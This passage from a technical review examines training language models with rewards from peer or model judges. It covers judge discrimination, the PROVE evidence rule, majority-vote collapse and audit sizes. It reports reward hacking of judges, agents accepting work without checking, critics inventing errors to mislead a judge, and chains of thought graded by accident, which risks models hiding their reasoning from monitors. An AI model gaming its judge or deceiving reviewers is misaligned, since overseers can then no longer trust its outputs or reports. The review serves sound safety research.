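With a weaker judge, discrimination can be negative, which means training favours wrong answers. For example, if the judge solves 30% of the questions and m is 60% (the match rate found for pairs of models in one of the multiple-choice collections described earlier), discrimination is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. It is certain to be positive only if the judge solves more than half of the questions.

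If the judge is another copy of the policy with the same reasoning budget, having it answer the question before judging amounts to voting, because the chance that it accepts an answer equals the chance that the policy gives that answer. If the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the judge accepts the wrong answer more often, and training makes that answer even more common.

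Zhou's experiment avoided this because the policy, which had to answer without reasoning at length, solved far fewer problems than the judge. The better-equipped judge in effect supplied an answer key that was 93% correct. CoMAS has no such gap in ability, because its solvers and scorers start as copies of one model and can all reason in writing. A CoMAS scorer that solved the problem before scoring would probably act much like one extra voter, although nobody seems to have tested this.

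### Tasks without a single answer

Exact matching works for whole numbers but fails for many other kinds of answer. In the copper-wire problem, a scorer that calculated 5,002 cm would reject the solution that gave 5,000 unless it allowed some tolerance. Exact matching can also reject a correct program, because two correct programs may share hardly any lines.

For programming problems, Zhou had the judge commit to its own solution, then use it to assess the policy's program. The bound doesn't apply here, because the judge still has to decide whether a program that differs from its solution is correct. The test used the earlier experiment in which a judge picks its favourite of 16 programs. The table gives the gap between the share of favourites the judge marked correct and the share that passed the unit tests.

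| Judge | Gap with ordinary judging (points) | Gap when the judge solves first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |

Solving first helped the larger judge and seems to have hurt the smaller one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion and ended with a gap of 22.5 points. So this change reduces the problem in programming but doesn't remove it.

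Some tasks are easier to check directly than by solving them first. In the Countdown puzzle, a judge only has to do the arithmetic in the proposed expression. Many expressions can reach the same target, so a judge that compared them with its own solution would reject valid ones. He and colleagues trained models on 4,000 such puzzles, with each model checking its own solutions. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the checker, and then recovered to more than half. Accuracy on new puzzles kept rising.

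The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from above 60% to above 80% under both versions of the checking prompt, while the base model of the same size improved under only one. A developer would still need ground truth to find out which prompt works.

### Rewarding evidence

Instead of improving the judge's opinion, a developer can reward the judge for having the right evidence. Luo and colleagues did this in the game described earlier, in which two agents review each other's work and may accept it only after receiving the complete log. Their method, PROVE, trains an agent with these rewards for its verdicts:

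| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always earns more by rejecting than by accepting, no matter how often the other agent is right. This removes the incentive to accept blindly. A penalty for accepting wrong work could also remove that incentive, but only if the penalty grew with the other agent's accuracy.

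A program, rather than a model, checks whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and looks for them in the other agent's messages, ignoring spaces and line breaks. If at least 99% of the pieces appear word for word, the log counts as received.

Each agent also sends messages, writes private notes and solves its own tasks, and PROVE rewards each of these steps separately. A message gets the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, since it affects what both of them can check. A note gets the same reward as the agent's next verdict. The steps an agent takes to solve a task get +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training compares each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks, so it can discourage a blind acceptance even in a run that otherwise went well.

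Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. When the log was too long to send, both agents accepted without it in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% after. Across all tests, agents solved 87.0% of tasks before training and 86.5% after, a difference well within chance.

The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and after 72% of those notes it accepted without the log in the next episode. The trained model wrote such notes 32% of the time and acted on 9% of them.

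PROVE's separate reward for solving tasks seems to matter. After four of the twelve training updates, a version without it solved 80.8% of its tasks in shorter games, compared with 86.7% for full PROVE. Both of its agents accepted blindly in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for full PROVE. Reviewing and solving use the same weights, so training only the reviewer can make the solver worse. CoMAS also shares weights between roles.

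### Receiving evidence and reading it

PROVE's reward ensures that the reviewer receives the evidence, but gives a weaker incentive to read it. Once the log has arrived, the reward depends on whether the verdict is right, as in the original game. If the other agent is right more often than the reviewer's checks are, the reviewer therefore still earns more by accepting everything that comes with a log than by studying the logs.

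The results are consistent with this concern. Agents that received the complete log accepted the work about 92% of the time, both before and after training. In the tests where the log was short enough to send, the published rates imply that trained agents accepted 15 of 28 wrong pieces of work, while untrained agents accepted 18 of 26. These counts are small, but they suggest the trained agents still missed many errors.

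In the tests where the log could not arrive, the trained agents rejected nearly everything, as the rule required, but such verdicts are weak evidence of whether the work was correct. A reward based on evidence ties acceptance to that evidence, and so to correctness only if the evidence reveals errors and the reviewer can find them.

PROVE also uses a good deal of ground truth. The training program needs a correctness label for each agent's work, both to reward the solver and to reward verdicts made with a log. Only the rule against accepting without a log works without these labels. The evidence must also come through a channel that the agents can't tamper with, since an agent could otherwise forge a log to get its partner's approval. Luo and colleagues suggest signed records of tool outputs, and note that their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess.

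For programming tasks in CoMAS, the evidence could be the recorded result of a test that the evaluator wrote and a computer ran. The evaluator could then no longer invent a failure, but it could still write a test with the wrong expected output, so someone would also have to check the test.

### Rewarding useful information

A reward can also depend on whether a message helps its readers find the right answer. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a task simple enough to measure this (a different Chen wrote *Multi-Agent Evolve*). Each of four options has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the option with the highest total is best. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to share ratings and request missing ones.

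A program keeps track of the ratings available to each agent. It considers every complete table that fits those ratings and has a single best option, treats all such tables as equally likely, and calculates the probability that each option is best. If agent i gives the correct option a probability P_i, the team's surprisal is

−Σ log₂ P_i

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this sum, measured in bits.

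Suppose an agent is choosing between two options, A and B, which are level on all known ratings and have one rating missing each. A is better, but the agent can't tell, so P = 1/2. If a teammate reports that A's missing rating is +1, B's must be 0 or −1, since the task excludes ties. P rises to 1, and the message is worth log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If A's missing rating is 0, B's could be −1 or +1, so P stays at 1/2 and the message is worth nothing yet. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is also worth nothing.

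This resembles the peer prediction score, but it uses the probability of the correct option instead of another agent's answer, so agents get no reward for following a shared convention unrelated to the ratings.

An agent might still invent a rating that happens to point to the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore reward a rating only if it is correct and the agent had seen it or heard it from a teammate, and they penalize invented ratings. They also don't penalize an agent for a true rating that at first points the wrong way, such as a single poor rating for the best option. A question earns a reward based on how much a truthful reply would help. Agents earn separate rewards for choosing an option that fits the ratings they have and for adding those ratings up correctly.

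Chen and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters this way, then tested them on seven other collaboration tasks in ordinary language. The average score rose by 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 for Gemma-3-4B. When only the team's final result was rewarded, the same models gained 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 points. Both kinds of reward are based on ground truth, so the difference probably comes from identifying which message deserved credit, which a reward for the final result doesn't do even when it is accurate.

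The trained agents shared more information, but not every part of their discussions improved. On one task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of the facts that only they knew, up from 68.5%. In conversations pooled across the three models, the share with missing or incomplete checking fell from 51.3% to 45.9%, but the share with incorrect checking stayed at about 20%. Incorrect checking is the more serious problem when the reward depends on agents judging one another's solutions.

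The method needs more external ground truth than any other remedy here, because the program must be given every fact in the table. It also uses a language model to help extract ratings from the messages, and extraction errors can make the reward wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. They train on the artificial task and hope that the habits carry over, which happened in part.

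### Taking the vote from somewhere else

Majority-vote training collapses when the policy keeps rewarding its own most common answers. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken this feedback loop by taking the votes from a different question or a different model.

In the first version, each question is paired with a rephrased one, for example with a new story around the same calculation. The model answers both, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. A mistake caused by one wording then earns less reward, because it is less likely to be the majority answer to the other.

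In the second version, a teacher supplies the majority answers. The teacher is a copy of the policy that changes more slowly:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × policy

If α were 0.99, for example, the teacher would take about 69 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the policy. The actual α rises during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. A third version combines the teacher with the rephrased questions.

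The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, in percent, after training on competition mathematics.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Ground truth | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
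| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat ordinary voting on the first three benchmarks but did worse on AIME, the hardest. The untrained model's GSM8K score is surprisingly low for a model that already solved 72% of MATH-500, a harder benchmark. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from giving answers in the expected form.

Zhang and colleagues report stable training and, in some cases, better results than with ground-truth rewards. But neither version removes a mistake that the model makes under every wording. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to the rephrased ones, so its answers still agree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version the labels still come from the current policy and depend on the quality of the rephrasing.

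If the teacher were never updated, the policy couldn't shift its labels towards a new shared answer such as 0, but the labels would never improve either. A teacher that slowly follows the policy can pick up both the policy's improvements and its mistakes. The delay gives a developer more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't filter out the mistakes.

### Limiting how far a bad reward can go

Small training sets can prevent a collapse without making the reward more accurate. He and colleagues showed this by training a model on 32 problems chosen so that its most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After about 100 steps of majority-vote training, every label was wrong, but the model still improved on two mathematics competitions outside the training set.

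He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, and training on 512 problems roughly doubled that divergence. The improvement in the test with wrong labels can't have come from learning which training answers were correct. As with the random rewards discussed earlier, training may have strengthened behaviors the model already had.

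Early stopping also doesn't change how the reward is computed. It keeps the early improvement and avoids the later decline, provided the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't tell when from the reward, because it keeps rising during the decline. No single stopping time suits all models, either. In short test runs with settings that speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps.

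In those runs, He and colleagues defined collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. They found models that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with ground truth, so a short run can help a developer choose a model. Calculating the share of correct rewards requires ground truth, although they describe the measure as needing none. The 1% threshold is also far too late a point to stop training, because almost every reward is wrong by then. A hidden audit would let a developer stop when accuracy on separate questions starts to fall.

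A penalty for moving away from the initial model limits how much training can raise an answer's probability. Suppose one answer to a question always earns 1 and all others earn 0. Training then multiplies that answer's initial odds by e^(1/β) only once, however long it lasts. This is the multiplier from the sharpening argument, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% therefore stops at 64% instead of approaching 100%. With β = 0.1, the limit is above 99.9%, so the penalty provides almost no protection.

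The penalty limits learning equally whether the rewarded answer is right or wrong. A strong penalty therefore prevents useful learning as well as harmful learning, and it doesn't make a misleading reward helpful. For majority voting, He and colleagues tried adjusting the penalty, among other fixes, with little lasting success. A positive penalty would be easy to test in CoMAS, but it couldn't make the scorers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

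### Training on worked reasoning first

Rahman and colleagues changed the policy before reinforcement learning began. They started with Llama-3.2-3B because its instruction-tuned version had failed to learn from weak rewards. When they replaced correct labels with wrong ones, that version's training reward still rose almost as fast, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

They fine-tuned the base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, teaching some models to write out full reasoning before the answer and others to give only the final solution. Before fine-tuning, they had trained some models in each group on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all the models with majority-vote rewards, with only eight correctly labelled problems, or with wrong labels on 70% of the problems.

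Under majority voting, only the models that had learned from full reasoning improved substantially. The extra mathematical text increased the improvement but wasn't enough without the reasoning. The same was true with eight problems. With mostly wrong labels, the models needed the extra text to improve, and those that also had the reasoning did best.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to faithfulness, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. Another language model rated the steps as more faithful after training on full reasoning. Faithfulness may be the cause, but the fine-tuned models could also have become better at mathematics in general, since the full-reasoning examples contained about four times as many tokens as the others (roughly 1 billion compared with 0.27 billion).

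Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned only on reasoning that led to a correct answer. This is the one change to training that could make a majority-vote reward more accurate. The reward formula stays the same, but a policy that reasons better should give the correct answer more often, so that answer should win more votes. Measuring the share of majority-vote labels that are correct before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation directly. The method needs ground truth in advance to identify which reasoning to keep.

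In CoMAS, the same preparation might also make the agents better evaluators and scorers, but it might equally make their mistakes more alike if they all learned from the same examples.

### The remedies compared

None of these experiments used a reward that came only from agents discussing one another's solutions, so it is uncertain whether the changes would help CoMAS. The table lists the closest setting in which researchers tested each change.

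| Remedy | Failure addressed | Ground truth needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers first | Accepting convincing mistakes | Some known answers, to confirm that the judge can solve the task | Self-judging |
| Reward for evidence (PROVE) | Accepting without checking | Correctness of the agents' work during training | Two agents reviewing each other, with ground-truth rewards |
| Reward for useful information | Withheld or invented facts | Every fact in the training task | Team discussion, with ground-truth rewards |
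| Rephrased questions or slow teacher | Collapse onto a shared answer | None for the reward | Majority voting |
| Small training set | Collapse onto a shared answer | None for the reward | Majority voting |
| Early stopping | Late fall in accuracy | A hidden audit | Majority voting |
| Penalty for leaving the initial model | Moving too far towards a bad reward | None for the reward | Majority voting |
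| Worked reasoning first | Failure to learn from weak rewards | Correct final answers for the examples | Majority voting |

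## How far can the reward be trusted where no answer key exists?

Developers have the most to gain from discussion rewards on tasks without an answer key, which are also the tasks where they can't compare the reward with ground truth. They have to argue from the tasks they can check, and the argument has three premises:

1. The reward tracked correctness on tasks with an answer key.
2. The tasks without one are similar.
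3. The policy has not since learned to exploit the judge.

If all three hold, the reward tracks correctness on the unchecked tasks too.

In CoMAS, the reward tracked correctness only weakly, with a discrimination of about 0.05. If the judge's discrimination were 0.06 lower on legal advice than on chemistry, it would be negative on legal advice, and training would favour the worse answers. A judge that starts at 0.9 could lose 0.6 and still be useful. The case for trusting the reward without an answer key would be stronger if discrimination were measured within questions, on the policy's current answers, with a margin of error small enough to exclude zero.

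### How similar are the tasks?

Some tasks have answer keys because their answers are short and definite, and such answers are also easier for a model to check. A judge can redo the arithmetic in a Countdown solution, but it has no comparable procedure for a literature review. Results on tasks with keys therefore probably overstate how well the same judge does on tasks without them. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

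How far the reward can be trusted can differ even between neighbouring subjects. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. A model judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training involved no agent discussion, so this is evidence about model judges in general.

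GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked a criterion as met in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively. Testing GPT-4o-mini only on medicine would have underestimated this error rate in science by about half.

It is also hard to know in advance which similarities matter. When Elasky and colleagues compared pairs of models, the critic's advantage over the judge in recognising correct answers predicted where the critic would help the judge. The gap between solving problems and checking them did not, though it might seem the natural predictor. A developer needs labelled answers to measure the critic's advantage.

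On open-ended tasks, a judge may apply its criteria correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric that lists what an answer should contain doesn't penalise false statements that the list doesn't cover.

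A developer could test the similarity premise by withholding the answer key for a subject that has one. They would tune the judge on mathematics and programming, predict how well it will tell correct answers from incorrect ones in chemistry, and then check that prediction against the chemistry key. If such predictions fail for subjects with keys, there is little reason to trust them for subjects without keys. More direct evidence would come from experts who label a sample of the unchecked tasks, or from questions whose answers arrive later, such as forecasts.

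### Has the policy learned to exploit the judge?

A check made before training can quickly become outdated. The discrimination of Zhou's judge fell by 0.25 in two rounds, which is five times CoMAS's total discrimination.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a similar decline on their open-ended questions. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

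The training reward did not reflect the medical model's decline on HealthBench, a separate test of health questions. With the weaker judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training.

Most of the wrongly credited answers were fairly ordinary. In a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, though the stronger judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often.

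The three stronger models' verdicts aren't ground truth either, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger judge to check the training judge, acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors may change with the policy. Zhou's results make this a serious concern, since training against a small judge also led larger judges to accept more wrong answers.

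One possible warning sign can be measured without labels or a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. Over four runs, this measure rose and fell with the scores given by stronger models (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it has been compared only with other models' verdicts, and it requires a written rubric for each question, which CoMAS doesn't have. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes detecting such hacking in rubric-based training as largely unexplored.

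Auditing only the checkable tasks would catch tricks that raise the reward on every task, such as writing comments that impersonate the judge, but would miss tricks that raise it only on the unchecked tasks, such as inventing legal precedents.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The CoMAS agents had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and most of the policies in the self-judging and majority-vote experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion. Tests with larger models give no sign that size removes the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, probably the most capable policy in any of these training experiments, and it also learned to exploit a lone judge.

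### What an audit costs

An audit on the unchecked tasks themselves would bypass the argument from similarity, at the price of labelling answers by hand. For a rate p measured on n independent answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. Setting m to 0.05 gives n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 384.2, so 385 labelled answers measure the policy's accuracy to within 5 points. (The pass rate needs no labels, so a developer can measure it on as many answers as the judge can read.)

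Discrimination takes many more answers, because it is the difference between two rates and each has its own error. With n correct and n wrong answers,

m = 1.96 × √([T(1 − T) + F(1 − F)]/n)

Suppose the judge accepts about 30% of both correct and wrong answers, roughly as in CoMAS. Each product is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. To measure a discrimination of 0.05 to within 0.025, the audit needs n = 1.96² × 0.42/0.025² ≈ 2,582, or about 2,600 correct and 2,600 wrong answers. An audit of that size would distinguish 0.05 from zero about 97.5% of the time. With 385 answers, half of them correct, the margin of error is about 0.09, which is larger than the 0.05 being measured.

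If a share a of the answers is correct, the total number to label is 1.96² × 0.21/(a(1 − a)m²). This number grows when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because incorrect or correct answers, respectively, are then scarce.

| Margin of error in discrimination | Answers to label, 50% correct | 20% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 323 | 505 | 897 |
| ±0.05 | 1,291 | 2,017 | 3,586 |
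| ±0.025 | 5,164 | 8,068 | 14,342 |

A few hundred labels can reveal a collapse like the one in Zhou's experiment, but confirming that a weak reward is better than none takes thousands.

If an expert needs half an hour per answer, 385 labels take about 190 hours and 5,164 take about 2,600, which is more than a year of full-time work. Experts also make mistakes. If half the answers are correct and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true discrimination of 0.05 would be measured as 0.04, and the same relative precision would require about 1.6 times as many labels.

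Several answers to one question also provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, measuring accuracy to the same precision takes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many answers, or about 960 instead of 385.

### When the audit becomes a target

Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training, and all of them are right 45% of the time. An audit of 385 answers from each version has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, so the developer would report an accuracy of nearly 50% and a gain of almost 5 points that doesn't exist. Auditing every version on the same questions makes the errors correlated, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it.

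The same thing happens when developers revise a judge's instructions until the audit looks good. The final wording partly fits the answers in the audit, so the judge's measured false-positive rate will be too low.

A second set of labelled answers solves this if nobody looks at it until the choice is final. Luck on the first set doesn't affect scores on the second, so the winning version in the example would score about 45% there on average. If the developer dislikes the result and chooses again, the second set has become part of the selection, and the next measurement needs a third set.

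However, fresh questions don't correct a flaw in the labels. If the experts rate long answers too highly, choosing models by these labels favours those that write long answers, and a second set labelled by the same experts will favour them too. The labels for the second set should come from different experts or a different kind of check.

### What developers report

AI companies already use models as graders when training products they release. Two recent accounts of mistakes are about what the reward was based on, and don't show how often the scores were right.

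OpenAI tries not to grade a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers, because a model rewarded for well-behaved thoughts may learn to leave out incriminating ones while still misbehaving. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found some training runs had graded the CoT anyway, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed.

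Anthropic made a similar error. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that about 8% of chains of thought had accidentally reached the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Material from a hidden audit could leak into the reward in the same way. Large developers have failed to keep material out of a reward despite a stated policy of doing so, so a written rule isn't enough. Searching the prompts automatically, as Zhou did in the programming tests, takes little effort compared with producing the labels.

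### Can discussion replace outside checks?

Kenton and colleagues make a reasonable case for rewards from model judges. A judge can weigh several aims at once without a separate reward for each task, and developers can naturally use last year's model to judge this year's. They hope to extend debate to tasks such as summarising long documents and open-ended research. In their experiment, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without labels can't tell where the peak is.

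In tests by Qiu and colleagues with models of up to 405 billion parameters, ordinary judges did worse than chance when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Human judges aren't perfect either, since training on human feedback can produce convincing but false answers.

Zhou takes the opposite view, that any improvement measured by a reference-free judge is suspect until an independent check confirms it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the debate experiments. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for labelling them right or wrong, but learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise the truth, earn a reward for defending it, and still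 fail to persuade the judge. In CoMAS, the evaluator doesn't even earn a reward for confirming a correct solution.

On present evidence, Zhou's view is the safer one. Researchers used ground truth to find that a critic's word limit or a particular judge's instructions kept the reward in line with task success. Their results are a reason to try discussion rewards on new tasks, but not to stop checking those rewards against ground truth.

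Even without an answer key, experts could audit many of the tasks that developers call unverifiable. A doctor, for example, can grade a medical answer that no program can. Where experts can't judge the answer either, the developer has only the argument from similarity.

### How much trust each use needs

Using the reward to rank a few samples requires the least trust in it, because ranking doesn't change the weights and a bad choice affects only one answer. If the published CoMAS figures are representative, choosing a solution the agents accepted at the last check, instead of a random one, would have raised the chance of a correct answer from about 46% to 50%. But the judge's approval shouldn't be reported as a measure of quality. When Zhou had an 8-billion-parameter model choose the best of 16 answers to AIME 2024 competition problems, its approval rate for the chosen answers was 35 percentage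 points higher than their accuracy.

A short training run needs a judge whose discrimination is positive at the start, and an audit before and after the run. The developer can restore the old weights if accuracy falls. Auditing 385 answers each time would detect a fall of about 7 points, but not one of 2. The closest precedent, by He and colleagues, is encouraging. Their model's accuracy rose and then held steady when they trained it with majority votes on 40 competition problems, whereas training on about 17,000 problems ended in the usual decline.

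Long unattended training relies on the policy never finding an exploit in thousands of steps, and no experiment supports that assumption for discussion rewards. Debate with a word limit comes closest to supporting it, but only on mathematics. Regular audits would make a long run more defensible, but they would mean not leaving it unattended.

Rewards for honesty or safety need the most trust, because a successful deception is an answer that the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing the policy to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But the misbehaviour was prompted rather than learned, and solving the problem was probably the easier way to win. When they also weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge continued to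 accept these false claims.

Deception may also be rare, and an audit has to be large to rule out rare failures. Zhou's best judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the upper limit on its false-positive rate is still 1.0% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 wrong answers with none accepted. An honesty audit would need the same number of answers known to be deceptive. The easiest way to get them is to instruct a model to deceive, but a judge that catches those answers may still miss deceptive answers that training has selected for getting past it.
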